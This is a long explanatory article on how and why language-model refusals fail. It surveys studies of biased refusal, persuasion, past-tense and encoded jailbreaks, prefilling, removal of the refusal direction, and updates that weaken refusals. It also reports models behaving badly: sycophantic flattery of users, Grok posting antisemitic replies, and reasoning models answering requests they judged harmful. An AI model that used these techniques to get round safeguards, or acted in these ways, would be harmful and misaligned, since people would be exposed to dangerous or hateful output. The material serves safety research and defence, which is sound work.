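Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the targeted group instead. They inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 requests for demeaning text and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the models refused most often when the requests targeted transgender, Mexican or Jewish people, and least often when they targeted Americans, Canadians, French people and Taoists, among others. On gender, only GPT-4o showed no statistically significant differences.

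Naming a marginalized group made compliance more likely in one study and less likely in the other. Both results would follow if training had taught the models to favor marginalized groups, whether as users or as potential victims.

Uneven protection also gives an attacker a way around a refusal. Khorramrouz and Levy took demeaning text that Llama had written about one group and asked the model to adapt it to a group it had refused to target. Their annotators judged that this worked in about 90% of 500 attempts, although the model sometimes toned the text down. They tried the attack only on Llama. If it works on other models too, the groups a model protects best are hardly safer than the others.

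*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) is a larger audit, but the 21 open models it tested, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, are also old. It found that models tend to protect prominent racial and religious groups better than people with disabilities. The highest rate of harmful answers for any group was 8.99%, from the small Indian model Airavata on hostile prompts about mental disability. So models don't favor all marginalized groups, and an attacker might look for the ones that safety training neglected.

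Lee and Seong added an instruction to the prompt to try to make models treat groups more equally. The gap between groups narrowed in all three models they tested, from 8.8 points to 2.9 in Llama 2. The other two models, however, also complied more often with users from privileged groups, so they became fairer but not clearly safer.

### Deference or a more plausible request?

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social pressure much as people do, without the human experience behind it. But a model that answers a famous chemist's questions about chemistry more readily than a stranger's may just be making a sensible guess from information it can't check, since the chemist is more likely to have a good reason for asking. If the model is yielding to social cues, developers can train it to ignore them, but if it is judging plausibility, it needs better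 ways to check what users claim.

Some of the cues added little or no legitimacy. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the person asking for a steroid recipe changed from an unknown woman to the listener's sister. A sister has no better reason to want the recipe, although the model might take her to be less dangerous than a stranger. In the reciprocity example, the user supplied the same related instructions either as a photograph or, as a bigger favor, written out by hand. Across the reciprocity tests, the bigger favor raised compliance by seven points. The effect is small, but it's hard to see how handwriting could make a request more legitimate.

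Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that models are more likely to do something if the prompt says a survey of people recommended it, while a survey of AIs has no effect. They gave no figures. The result fits the idea that models learned social patterns from human writing, which has few examples of anyone following the advice of AIs. It would also make sense if models treat human opinion as better evidence of what is acceptable.

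Other results favor the plausibility explanation. The 2026 control prompt for social proof mentioned that university chemistry courses commonly discuss the synthesis, and controls of this kind got 57% compliance with no further persuasion. The control for unity, in which a stranger asks the question, got 23%. These prompts differ in other ways too, but an academic setting is the sort of detail that makes a chemistry question look ordinary.

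Jordan's main experiment is the best evidence against models having a general human-like psychology. It used the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 field experiment with people, this raised compliance from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan wrote 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which institution of a given kind deserves some criticism. In the large request, Jordan demanded a ranking of every such institution and insisted that it was objectively correct.

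| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The effect reversed between Opus and Gemini, even though they were about equally willing to answer the direct question, which suggests that models don't simply copy human reactions. Detection doesn't seem to explain the reversal, because none of the 5,400 replies mentioned a persuasion tactic. As with people, retreating from a larger version of the same request worked better on all nine models than retreating from an unrelated request. These results aren't evidence of a new jailbreak, because the questions weren't harmful and the technique gave no model a significant gain on refused requests from public benchmarks.

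What the request asked for mattered much more. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The models answered 263 of them every time once they were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. No persuasive cue in these studies affected current models as consistently, but the rewritten requests no longer ask for what an attacker would want.

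*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines the internals of open models to find how persuasive text gets them to answer a factual question wrongly. A few attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, responded to persuasive keywords. Other heads later in the network then copied the answer that the first group had marked. These findings suggest a mechanism that involves neither human-like deference nor a judgment of plausibility. The study covered only multiple-choice questions, so the same mechanism may not apply to refusals.

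The explanations probably apply to different cues. Plausibility can't easily explain the handwritten notes, and human psychology can't explain the difference between Opus and Gemini. According to earlier work that Jordan cites, models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a more direct test is possible. If a claim of authority makes a request look legitimate, the internal measure of harm should fall along with the chance of refusal. If only the chance of refusal falls, the model has become more likely to comply with a request that it still represents as harmful.

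### Why developers can't just remove these biases

A model that ignored context would be safer against some of these attacks but much less useful. If a hospital's system prompt says that a chatbot's users are nurses, for example, the model should take that into account when one of them asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. Agreeing with users is also often right, as when someone points out a bug in the model's code. The tendency to stay consistent is useful too, since a user who has asked for short answers in French doesn't want to repeat the request every time.

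Unequal treatment of groups is much harder to justify, but crude attempts to prevent it also cause problems. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one case its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud to be Jewish. The mention of the group seems to have triggered the refusal, regardless of what the user said about it.

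Models that refuse more often aren't reliably safer. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation with the rate of answering harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same rates were 0.80% and 0.16%, so a model can keep both low.

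Developers can instead limit what a model will do on the basis of an unverified claim. A model might reasonably tell someone who claims to be a nurse the maximum dose of a common painkiller, but it shouldn't give them instructions for making a nerve agent. Companies that build on a model can also verify some claims themselves. The publisher, for example, could have its editors log in, then use the system prompt to tell the chatbot which users are editors. The chatbot could then discuss the ending with the real editor and refuse a reader who only says she is one.

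## Attacks that use gaps left by refusal training

A login system would stop readers from posing as the publisher's editor, but it wouldn't stop a reader who just asks for the murderer's name in Welsh. If the chatbot refuses the request in English but answers it in Welsh, its refusal training has left a gap.

The examples in a model's refusal training don't settle how it should generalize to new requests. Suppose that every harmful request in the training data is an English command in the present tense. A model could fit this data perfectly by learning to refuse all harmful requests, or by learning to refuse only harmful English commands in the present tense. The difference would show only when someone sent a harmful request in another form, which the second model might not refuse. Wei and colleagues called this failure mismatched generalization. Their main example was requests encoded in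 Base64, but much more ordinary changes have worked too.

### Asking in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded harmful requests as questions about the past. For example, someone who wanted to cut down a stop sign would ask how people used to cut them down. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one up to 20 times. They sent each rewording to the target model separately and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers harmful. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for reworded ones.

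Most of that rise came from the wording itself. The first rewording worked for 57% of the requests, and the other 19 tries added 31 percentage points. Extra tries help because each one uses a new rewording and because the target model's output is partly random. But success rates often began to level off after about ten tries, well short of 100%, so some requests must have been much harder than others. Requests involving harassment, disinformation or sexual content were among the harder ones, probably because they contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense. The attack also worked less well on requests for something very specific, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge.

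The choice of judge also affected the success rates. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rate was 65% on GPT-4o and 25%, rather than 53%, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Past-tense requests still succeeded much more often than direct ones with every judge the researchers used.

They then repeated the experiment in the future tense. The table gives success within 20 rewordings, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
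|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |

This comparison is useful because the past-tense rewordings also turned commands into questions, and requests for a finished product into requests for information. On GPT-4o, the future tense worked on 61% of requests, so much of the effect probably came from these other changes. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past tense itself seems to have mattered a great deal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons. The training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat questions about history as more innocent. That assumption would often be sensible, since many people who ask how something happened are just curious about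 history.

To test whether missing examples had caused the gap, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They then attacked it with past-tense versions of the other 50 requests. Attack success fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the mix, and to zero when they made up 5%. The model had learned to refuse past-tense requests that weren't in its new training data, which suggests that it could already recognize the harm but had lacked the right examples.

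The fix also made the model refuse more borderline but harmless requests. It refused 3% of them before the fix, 6% with the smallest share of refusals in the training mix, 22% when refusals made up 5% of the mix, and 61% when they made up 30%. These requests weren't specifically about history, so the model may have refused real historical questions even more often. The researchers think more data would improve the trade-off.

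Reasoning before answering didn't stop past-tense requests from working on o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models. In successful attacks, according to the summary of its reasoning, the model often recognized that the request might be harmful but answered because the question was about the past. The answers tended to be vaguer than other models', and some would have been little use to an attacker. OpenAI's input filter had a similar gap, blocking 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

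All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since had time to add past-tense examples to their training. In the outside partner's 2026 test of Fable 5, none of 30 publicly known jailbreaks got harmful compliance. The old success rates are therefore poor evidence that the past tense still works on current models, but much better evidence that a model can refuse almost every direct request in a test and still have a gap that anyone could find by accident.

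### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Training examples may leave out some forms of request, and they may also leave out what a model should do once it has started to give a harmful answer. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens (the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time) of an answer.

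Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with versions that had only been pretrained. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At each position in an answer, they gave both versions of a model the instruction and the answer up to that point, and compared the probabilities the two versions assigned to the next token.

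The measure used was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the chat model gives a possible next token v the probability p(v) and the pretrained model gives it q(v), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)). It is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as a model with no refusal training would.

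A model can look safe in testing even if refusal training has only made the opening of a harmful answer less likely. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8 before training, for a total of 0.4. If training lowers the probability of the opening to 0.001 and doesn't change the other, the total falls to 0.0008, and a tester who sends direct requests will almost never get a harmful answer. But an attacker who can supply the opening will still get the rest with probability 0.8.

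Refusal training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues had pretrained models, which had received no refusal training, continue from the opening "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can therefore get nearly all the safety its training rewards just by making such an opening likely. People who write example answers have no natural reason to write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then stops. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that already refuses will rarely produce a harmful opening, so it gets almost no feedback on what to do after one.

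This helps explain the stop sign example, in which GPT-4 answered after being told to begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. A model may not follow such an instruction, so an attacker has more control with prefilling, a feature of some programming interfaces that lets the user write the start of the model's answer. Llama 2's chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

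Users can also get past a refusal opening by changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its tokens. Even if a refusal phrase is very probable, enough random samples will eventually include an answer that starts differently.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model on "safety recovery examples", in which the answer starts with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switches to a refusal. Such examples would hardly ever appear in ordinary training data because they read strangely. The training set used 256 harmful requests with their answers, and half of the time the harmful opening was left out. They also added harmless instructions to keep the model useful.

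| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Five tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| A suffix found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training worked best against prefilling, the attack most similar to the new examples. It only halved the success of the suffix attack, which adds a string of characters to the request to make an agreeable opening more likely. That attack presumably also works in some other way.

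Standard methods still leave later tokens less protected than they could be. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a common form of preference training with a method that presents the examples in planned stages, measuring how strongly each suppressed every token of an unsafe answer. On average across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. It also made the models more resistant to prefilling.

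Developers can also remove prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it as a way to enforce an output format or keep Claude in character during role-play. The company had stopped accepting prefilled answers by the time of its Claude 4.6 models. In its release notes for June 9, Anthropic (2026) lists prefilling as unsupported on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where trying it returns an error. Anthropic gives no reason there, so safety may not have been the motive. An attacker can now only ask these models for a particular opening, and the models can decline. Anyone running an open model can still write the start of its answer.

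### A direction for refusal

The token-by-token measurements show where in an answer refusal happens, but they show little about what produces it inside the model. Part of the explanation seems to be that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

A model represents text as long lists of numbers at each step of its processing. Arditi and colleagues recorded these lists for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at many places in each model and kept the difference that controlled refusal best.

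If each activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2), the difference would be (4, 0), so the refusal direction would run along the first number. To remove this direction, the researchers set the part of every activation that lies along it to zero, which would turn a harmful request at (6, 3) into (0, 3). In general, an activation x becomes x − (x·r)r, where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one. To strengthen refusal, they added the difference, which would move a harmless request from (1, 3) to (5, 3).

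"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed from their internal activations, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the poses could be dangerous.

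Removing the refusal direction requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't a prompt attack, but a prompt can have a similar effect. On a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix discovered by automated search suppressed the refusal direction on harmful requests to nearly the level seen on harmless ones. Random suffixes of the same length did not. With the suffix in place, the parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction drew mostly on the suffix instead of the harmful request. The result covers only one suffix on one model, and past-tense questions may not work the same way.

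The researchers' results also suggest that the direction isn't the only thing that makes the model refuse. After they edited the weights of Llama 2 70B to remove it, attacks succeeded 62.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 4.4% of the time with the model's default one, which contains safety instructions.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization instead of subtracting averages to search for directions that control refusal. They found cones, meaning sets of directions that can be mixed in any positive proportions and still control refusal. Some directions were also independent, in that interfering with one left the others' effects intact. There may therefore be several separate ways to weaken a model's refusals.

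*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 sets of requests that a model might refuse for different reasons, including harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests for something the model couldn't do. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

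Removing the direction for harmful requests almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. So the 2024 finding holds fairly well for the refusals that matter to a jailbreak, although it doesn't describe every kind of refusal and the direction Arditi and colleagues found isn't the only one that works.

It is less clear what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues allowed that it might stand for harm or danger instead of refusal itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the two are distinct. In a chat model's input, a few formatting markers follow the user's message and signal that the answer comes next. Activations at the end of the message grouped requests by whether they were harmful, while activations at the markers grouped them by whether the model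 would refuse. Leaving out the markers cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the same harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of model safety across languages, describes how a jailbreak may suppress a model's refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

The same seems to be true in the middle of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when, partway through a harmful answer, researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, the activations at those markers clearly registered the harm. The signal grew stronger as the answer went on, but it was much weaker at the answer's ordinary words. Shallow refusal may therefore leave a model with information about harm that it fails to use, and a developer might be able to use that information without teaching the model anything new about what is harmful.

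### Codes, languages and other forms

Encoding harmful requests was one of the earliest ways to test whether refusal training generalizes. Base64 worked fairly often on GPT-4 in 2023, but encodings added little to the rate of unsafe answers in the 2026 MLCommons benchmark of open models. Developers may have added encoded examples to their training, or the models may have become better at recognizing a harmful request after decoding it. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, a new encoding could still work.

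Refusals carry over to other languages better than one might expect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two 2024 studies in which preference training in English also changed models' behavior in other languages. They suggest this happens because models that learn mostly from English text seem to convert other languages into similar internal representations, so a refusal learned in English can apply to the same request in French. A model can't merge the past and present tenses this way because they mean different things.

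If this explanation is right, protection should be weakest in languages that a model has learned well enough to answer in, but not well enough to represent in the same way as English. In a language it has barely learned, it may not give a useful answer, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to interpret Base64. Tests that cover only a few languages can easily miss this middle group. Anthropic's test of Fable 5 covered seven languages, but its single score could hide poor results in one of them. The research on refusal directions has a similar limit. *Minionese* notes that Arditi and colleagues first demonstrated their result in English.

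The required answer format can also affect whether a model refuses. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models become less likely to refuse when they have to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. Its questions come from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The effect may occur because a single letter leaves no room for the phrases that usually begin a refusal. A letter gives an attacker much less information than a written explanation would, so the effect matters more to people who use such benchmarks to measure what a model knows than to attackers.

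Refusal training may also include few examples written as poetry. A test of poetry attacks should include a harmless poem. If the model refuses that too, as Claude v1.3 refused harmless role-play, it has probably just learned to refuse poetry in general, which makes it less useful to people who like to write poems.

### Whether the gaps share a cause

The evidence mostly suggests that these attacks don't all exploit the same flaw, so a developer probably can't stop the ones that use tenses, codes and languages with a single fix.

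*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied 35 kinds of attack to 300 harmful requests, for a total of more than 10,000 attempts on each of five small open models. The attacks included fixed openings and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the model's activations before it had written anything. On kinds of attack that appeared in their training data, the probes were at least 70% accurate for every model and more than 80% accurate for three of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

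Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and trained probes with each one left out in turn. A probe was usually right less than 70% of the time on the attack it hadn't trained on, and it often did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training, where the probes did better on attacks left out of training. They conclude that different attacks rely on different features of the prompt. Their probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether the content was harmful, so a safety classifier wouldn't necessarily miss the same attacks. Probes trained on a much wider range of attacks might also find a common feature.

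The past-tense experiments also suggest that the two attacks use different weaknesses. One of the models, R2D2, had extra training against suffixes found by automated search, yet past-tense questions succeeded on 98% of requests, the highest rate of any model tested. R2D2 was weakly protected to begin with, answering 23% of direct requests, so the two OpenAI models make a cleaner comparison. The newer one, GPT-4o, was much better protected than GPT-3.5 Turbo against suffixes but worse against past-tense questions. According to the Llama judge, suffixes written for another model succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o, while past-tense questions succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o.

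The refusal direction still suggests that the attacks have something in common, but it may be their result, a weak or missing refusal, rather than how they begin. To refuse, a model has to detect that a request is harmful, start a refusal, and keep to it as it writes. An unfamiliar code may stop the model from detecting the harm. Summaries of the o1 models' reasoning suggest that they often detected possible harm in past-tense questions and answered anyway. Prefilling skips the point at which the model would normally start to refuse. A developer would need different training examples to fix each of these failures. Researchers could find out which examples a given attack calls for with the test proposed for claims of authority, which measures harmfulness and refusal separately.

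In the meantime, a safety classifier that reads the model's answers can cover some of the gaps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that rejecting harmful answers is easier than anticipating every request that might lead to one, since a dangerous recipe contains much the same steps whether the user asked for it in the past tense, in Welsh or in verse. The classifier helps less if the user asks for the answer in code, because it must be able to read the code too.

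## Why an update can weaken refusals

The publisher's chatbot refused a question in Welsh in March but answered it in April, after an update that used only English examples. This unintended loss is a regression, meaning that a newer version of a system lacks some resistance an older version had. A developer can cause a regression by retraining a model's weights, rewriting its system prompt, adjusting a safety classifier, sending requests to a different model or compressing the model to save money, even if the change had another purpose.

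### Further training on harmless data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, often to suit it to a particular job. Examples of harmful answers weaken refusals, but harmless examples can too. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied when this happens in small open models.

Each training example pushes a model from the answer it would have given toward the answer in the example. An example that answers a harmless request the model would have refused therefore pushes the model away from refusing, as does an example that answers a harmful request. How much refusals weaken depends on whether the model learns something narrow, such as how to answer one odd kind of request, or becomes less inclined to refuse in general.

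The researchers inserted alarming words into harmless instructions so that Llama 3.1 8B often refused them, then trained the model to give the original harmless answers. When four such words came at the end of each instruction, the model refused 94% of the instructions before training and answered 5% of 520 harmful requests after it. When the same four words were scattered through each instruction, the model refused 91% before training and answered 69% of the harmful requests after it.

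The researchers think the model could learn to ignore words that always appeared in the same place, so its refusals didn't change, but couldn't do this with scattered words. A single scattered word had little effect because the model had refused only a third of those instructions to begin with. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers ran each condition once and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer, but the gap between 5% and 69% is large.

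They then had a program rewrite 1,000 harmless instructions to make refusals more likely. Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, flagged none of the rewritten examples. A judge scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after training on the rewritten data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The model trained on the rewritten data refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before, so someone using it for everyday work would not have noticed the change.

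Most of the damage appeared only when rewritten instructions made up more than 70% of the training data. So ordinary fine-tuning probably weakens refusals only a little, unless the data includes many harmless requests that the model would have refused.

### Refusal has no fixed place in the model

Refusals may be easy to disturb partly because no fixed set of components produces them. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal circuits, small groups of neurons that can produce refusals with the model's other neurons switched off. They found such circuits, containing less than 1% of the parameters, even in models that had only been pretrained. Switching off the circuit in Llama 3 8B raised its rate of harmful answers from 48% to 91%.

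The researchers then gave Llama 3 8B refusal training and searched for the circuit again in successive saved copies of the model, starting each search from the previous circuit. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if two circuits have 100 components each and share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Between neighboring copies, the overlap fell from 0.98 early in training to 0.78 later. The circuits found after several steps had an overlap of only about 0.60 with the original.

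Separate searches of a single copy also found different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.26. The model therefore seems to have several ways to produce a refusal, and training changes which components they use. This drift suggests that training for another purpose could accidentally disturb refusals, because refusals don't have a separate set of weights. It isn't evidence that refusals weakened in this case, since the training was safety training.

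Yu and colleagues tried to limit such side effects by restricting safety training to the weights in one circuit. In one test, Llama 3 8B trained this way gave harmful answers 5.7% of the time and refused needlessly 1.6% of the time, compared with 17.0% and 18.8% after standard fine-tuning. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the method again led to fewer needless refusals than standard fine-tuning, but more harmful answers (6.9% compared with 0.6%).

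A model that refuses less after harmless fine-tuning may still recognize harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning audio models suppressed their refusals but not their detection of harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the weakened refusals to damage to the mechanism that carries them out, on the output side of the network, and argues that this explains why refusals are both easy to lose and possible to recover.

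### Training a model to refuse less

Developers also deliberately train models to refuse less, because needless refusals annoy users. Safety fixes can add to these refusals, as the past-tense fix for GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The obvious fix is to train the model on harmless requests that it refuses, paired with helpful answers, which is close to the data that Wang and colleagues built. A careful developer would also include harmful requests paired with refusals to keep the model from overcorrecting, so the 69% in their experiment doesn't predict the effect of a real update. Even so, the boundary between answering and refusing has to move, and the model may then answer some harmful requests.

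Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They sent the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to two generations of models from four developers and had people rate the answers for harm.

| Older and newer model | Attack success, all prompts | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 30%, 26% | 9%, 27% |
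| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 12%, 20% | 5%, 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62%, 55% | 63%, 60% | 61%, 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39%, 34% | 31%, 33% | 47%, 35% |

The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than the older ones, and attacks on them succeeded more often. Ford and colleagues had no access to the training, so they couldn't confirm that one caused the other. The first round also had 17 raters and the second had 12, which may have affected the scores. The increase in successful attacks on GPT came entirely from prompts with images, and GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on text.

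Training a model to please its users can cause a related problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

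OpenAI's tests did not detect the change. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

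Users got this behavior without trying to, so it was a quirk in the model's manner rather than a jailbreak. But an update that makes a model more sycophantic could also make it easier to talk out of a refusal. A test that sends each harmful request only once could miss that change too.

### Fixes that cover one category

An update may close the gap a developer knows about and leave others open. In FAR.AI's comparison of two Grok versions, Timm and colleagues found that ten of the expert-designed attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks on it overall. The improvement in Grok's protection against biological misuse, whether from new training or a better filter, didn't carry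 over to explosives or hacking.

A fix can also miss some requests of the kind it targets. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a patch meant to make a model unlearn something may remove the visible behavior, but a paraphrased request can still bring it back. If the developer tested only the original wording, the patch would appear to work.

Changing the safety data can also change which jailbreaks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how closely pairs of models match in the jailbreaks that work on them, using a correlation in which 1 means a perfect match. Models trained with the same recipe had a correlation of about 0.81. Swapping the safety examples in one training stage lowered the correlation between the old and new versions to 0.56.

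Nearly all of that drop came from a large set of synthetic jailbreaks, where the correlation was 0.39. On human-written jailbreaks, it was 0.82, slightly higher than for models trained with the same recipe. The researchers split the results this way only after seeing the data, and they tried just one alternative set of safety examples. If the pattern holds, new safety data may help less than a developer hopes against human-written jailbreaks, while making the model vulnerable to synthetic ones that used to fail.

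### Changes that leave the weights alone

The system prompt is easy to change, and a change can affect a model's behavior at once. Anthropic's quick fix for Fable 5's advice on illegal drugs was in the app's system prompt, so a careless rewrite of that prompt could bring the problem back.

Grok's instructions caused a more public failure in July 2025. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI, Grok's developer, changed the chatbot's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

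xAI's own explanation was a faulty software update. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that a change to other code late on July 7 had unexpectedly brought in a set of outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes xAI's account of how it experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

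Telling a model to reflect a post's tone strengthens its tendency to fit the context. A user could then get a hateful reply simply by writing a hateful post. Elon Musk wrote at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts." The two changes came so close together that outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, but both changed the model's instructions, not its weights.

Adjusting a safety classifier can open a weakness too. Suppose a classifier scores each exchange from 0 to 1 for harm and blocks anything above 0.3. Programmers complain that it keeps blocking their work, so the developer raises the limit to 0.5. Their questions now get through, along with any harmful request that scores 0.4. The model must now refuse that request on its own, and if its refusal training has a gap there, an attack that used to fail will start to work. Timm and colleagues recommend several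 layers of screening because each can catch what the others miss. But a layer may also hide a weakness in the model until someone changes that layer.

Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. Suppose refusal training moved a weight from 0.51 to 0.54. If the compressed model can store only 0.5 or 0.6, both values become 0.5, which erases the training's effect on that weight. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a small Qwen model that refused to write a phishing template at full precision but wrote one without a jailbreak after compression to 4 bits.

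Compressing a model doesn't always weaken its refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models refuse more, and in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved their trustworthiness. But ordinary quality checks won't reveal whether compression has helped or harmed a model in these ways. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) describes a study in which compressed models predicted text about as well as before, although their toxicity and bias had changed significantly. The paper itself studies a different technique, which shortens long inputs before the model processes them. It argues that this can weaken the internal signals that normally trigger a refusal, because the technique is designed to preserve the text's meaning and not its effect on refusals.

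### Three Claude models under the same attacks

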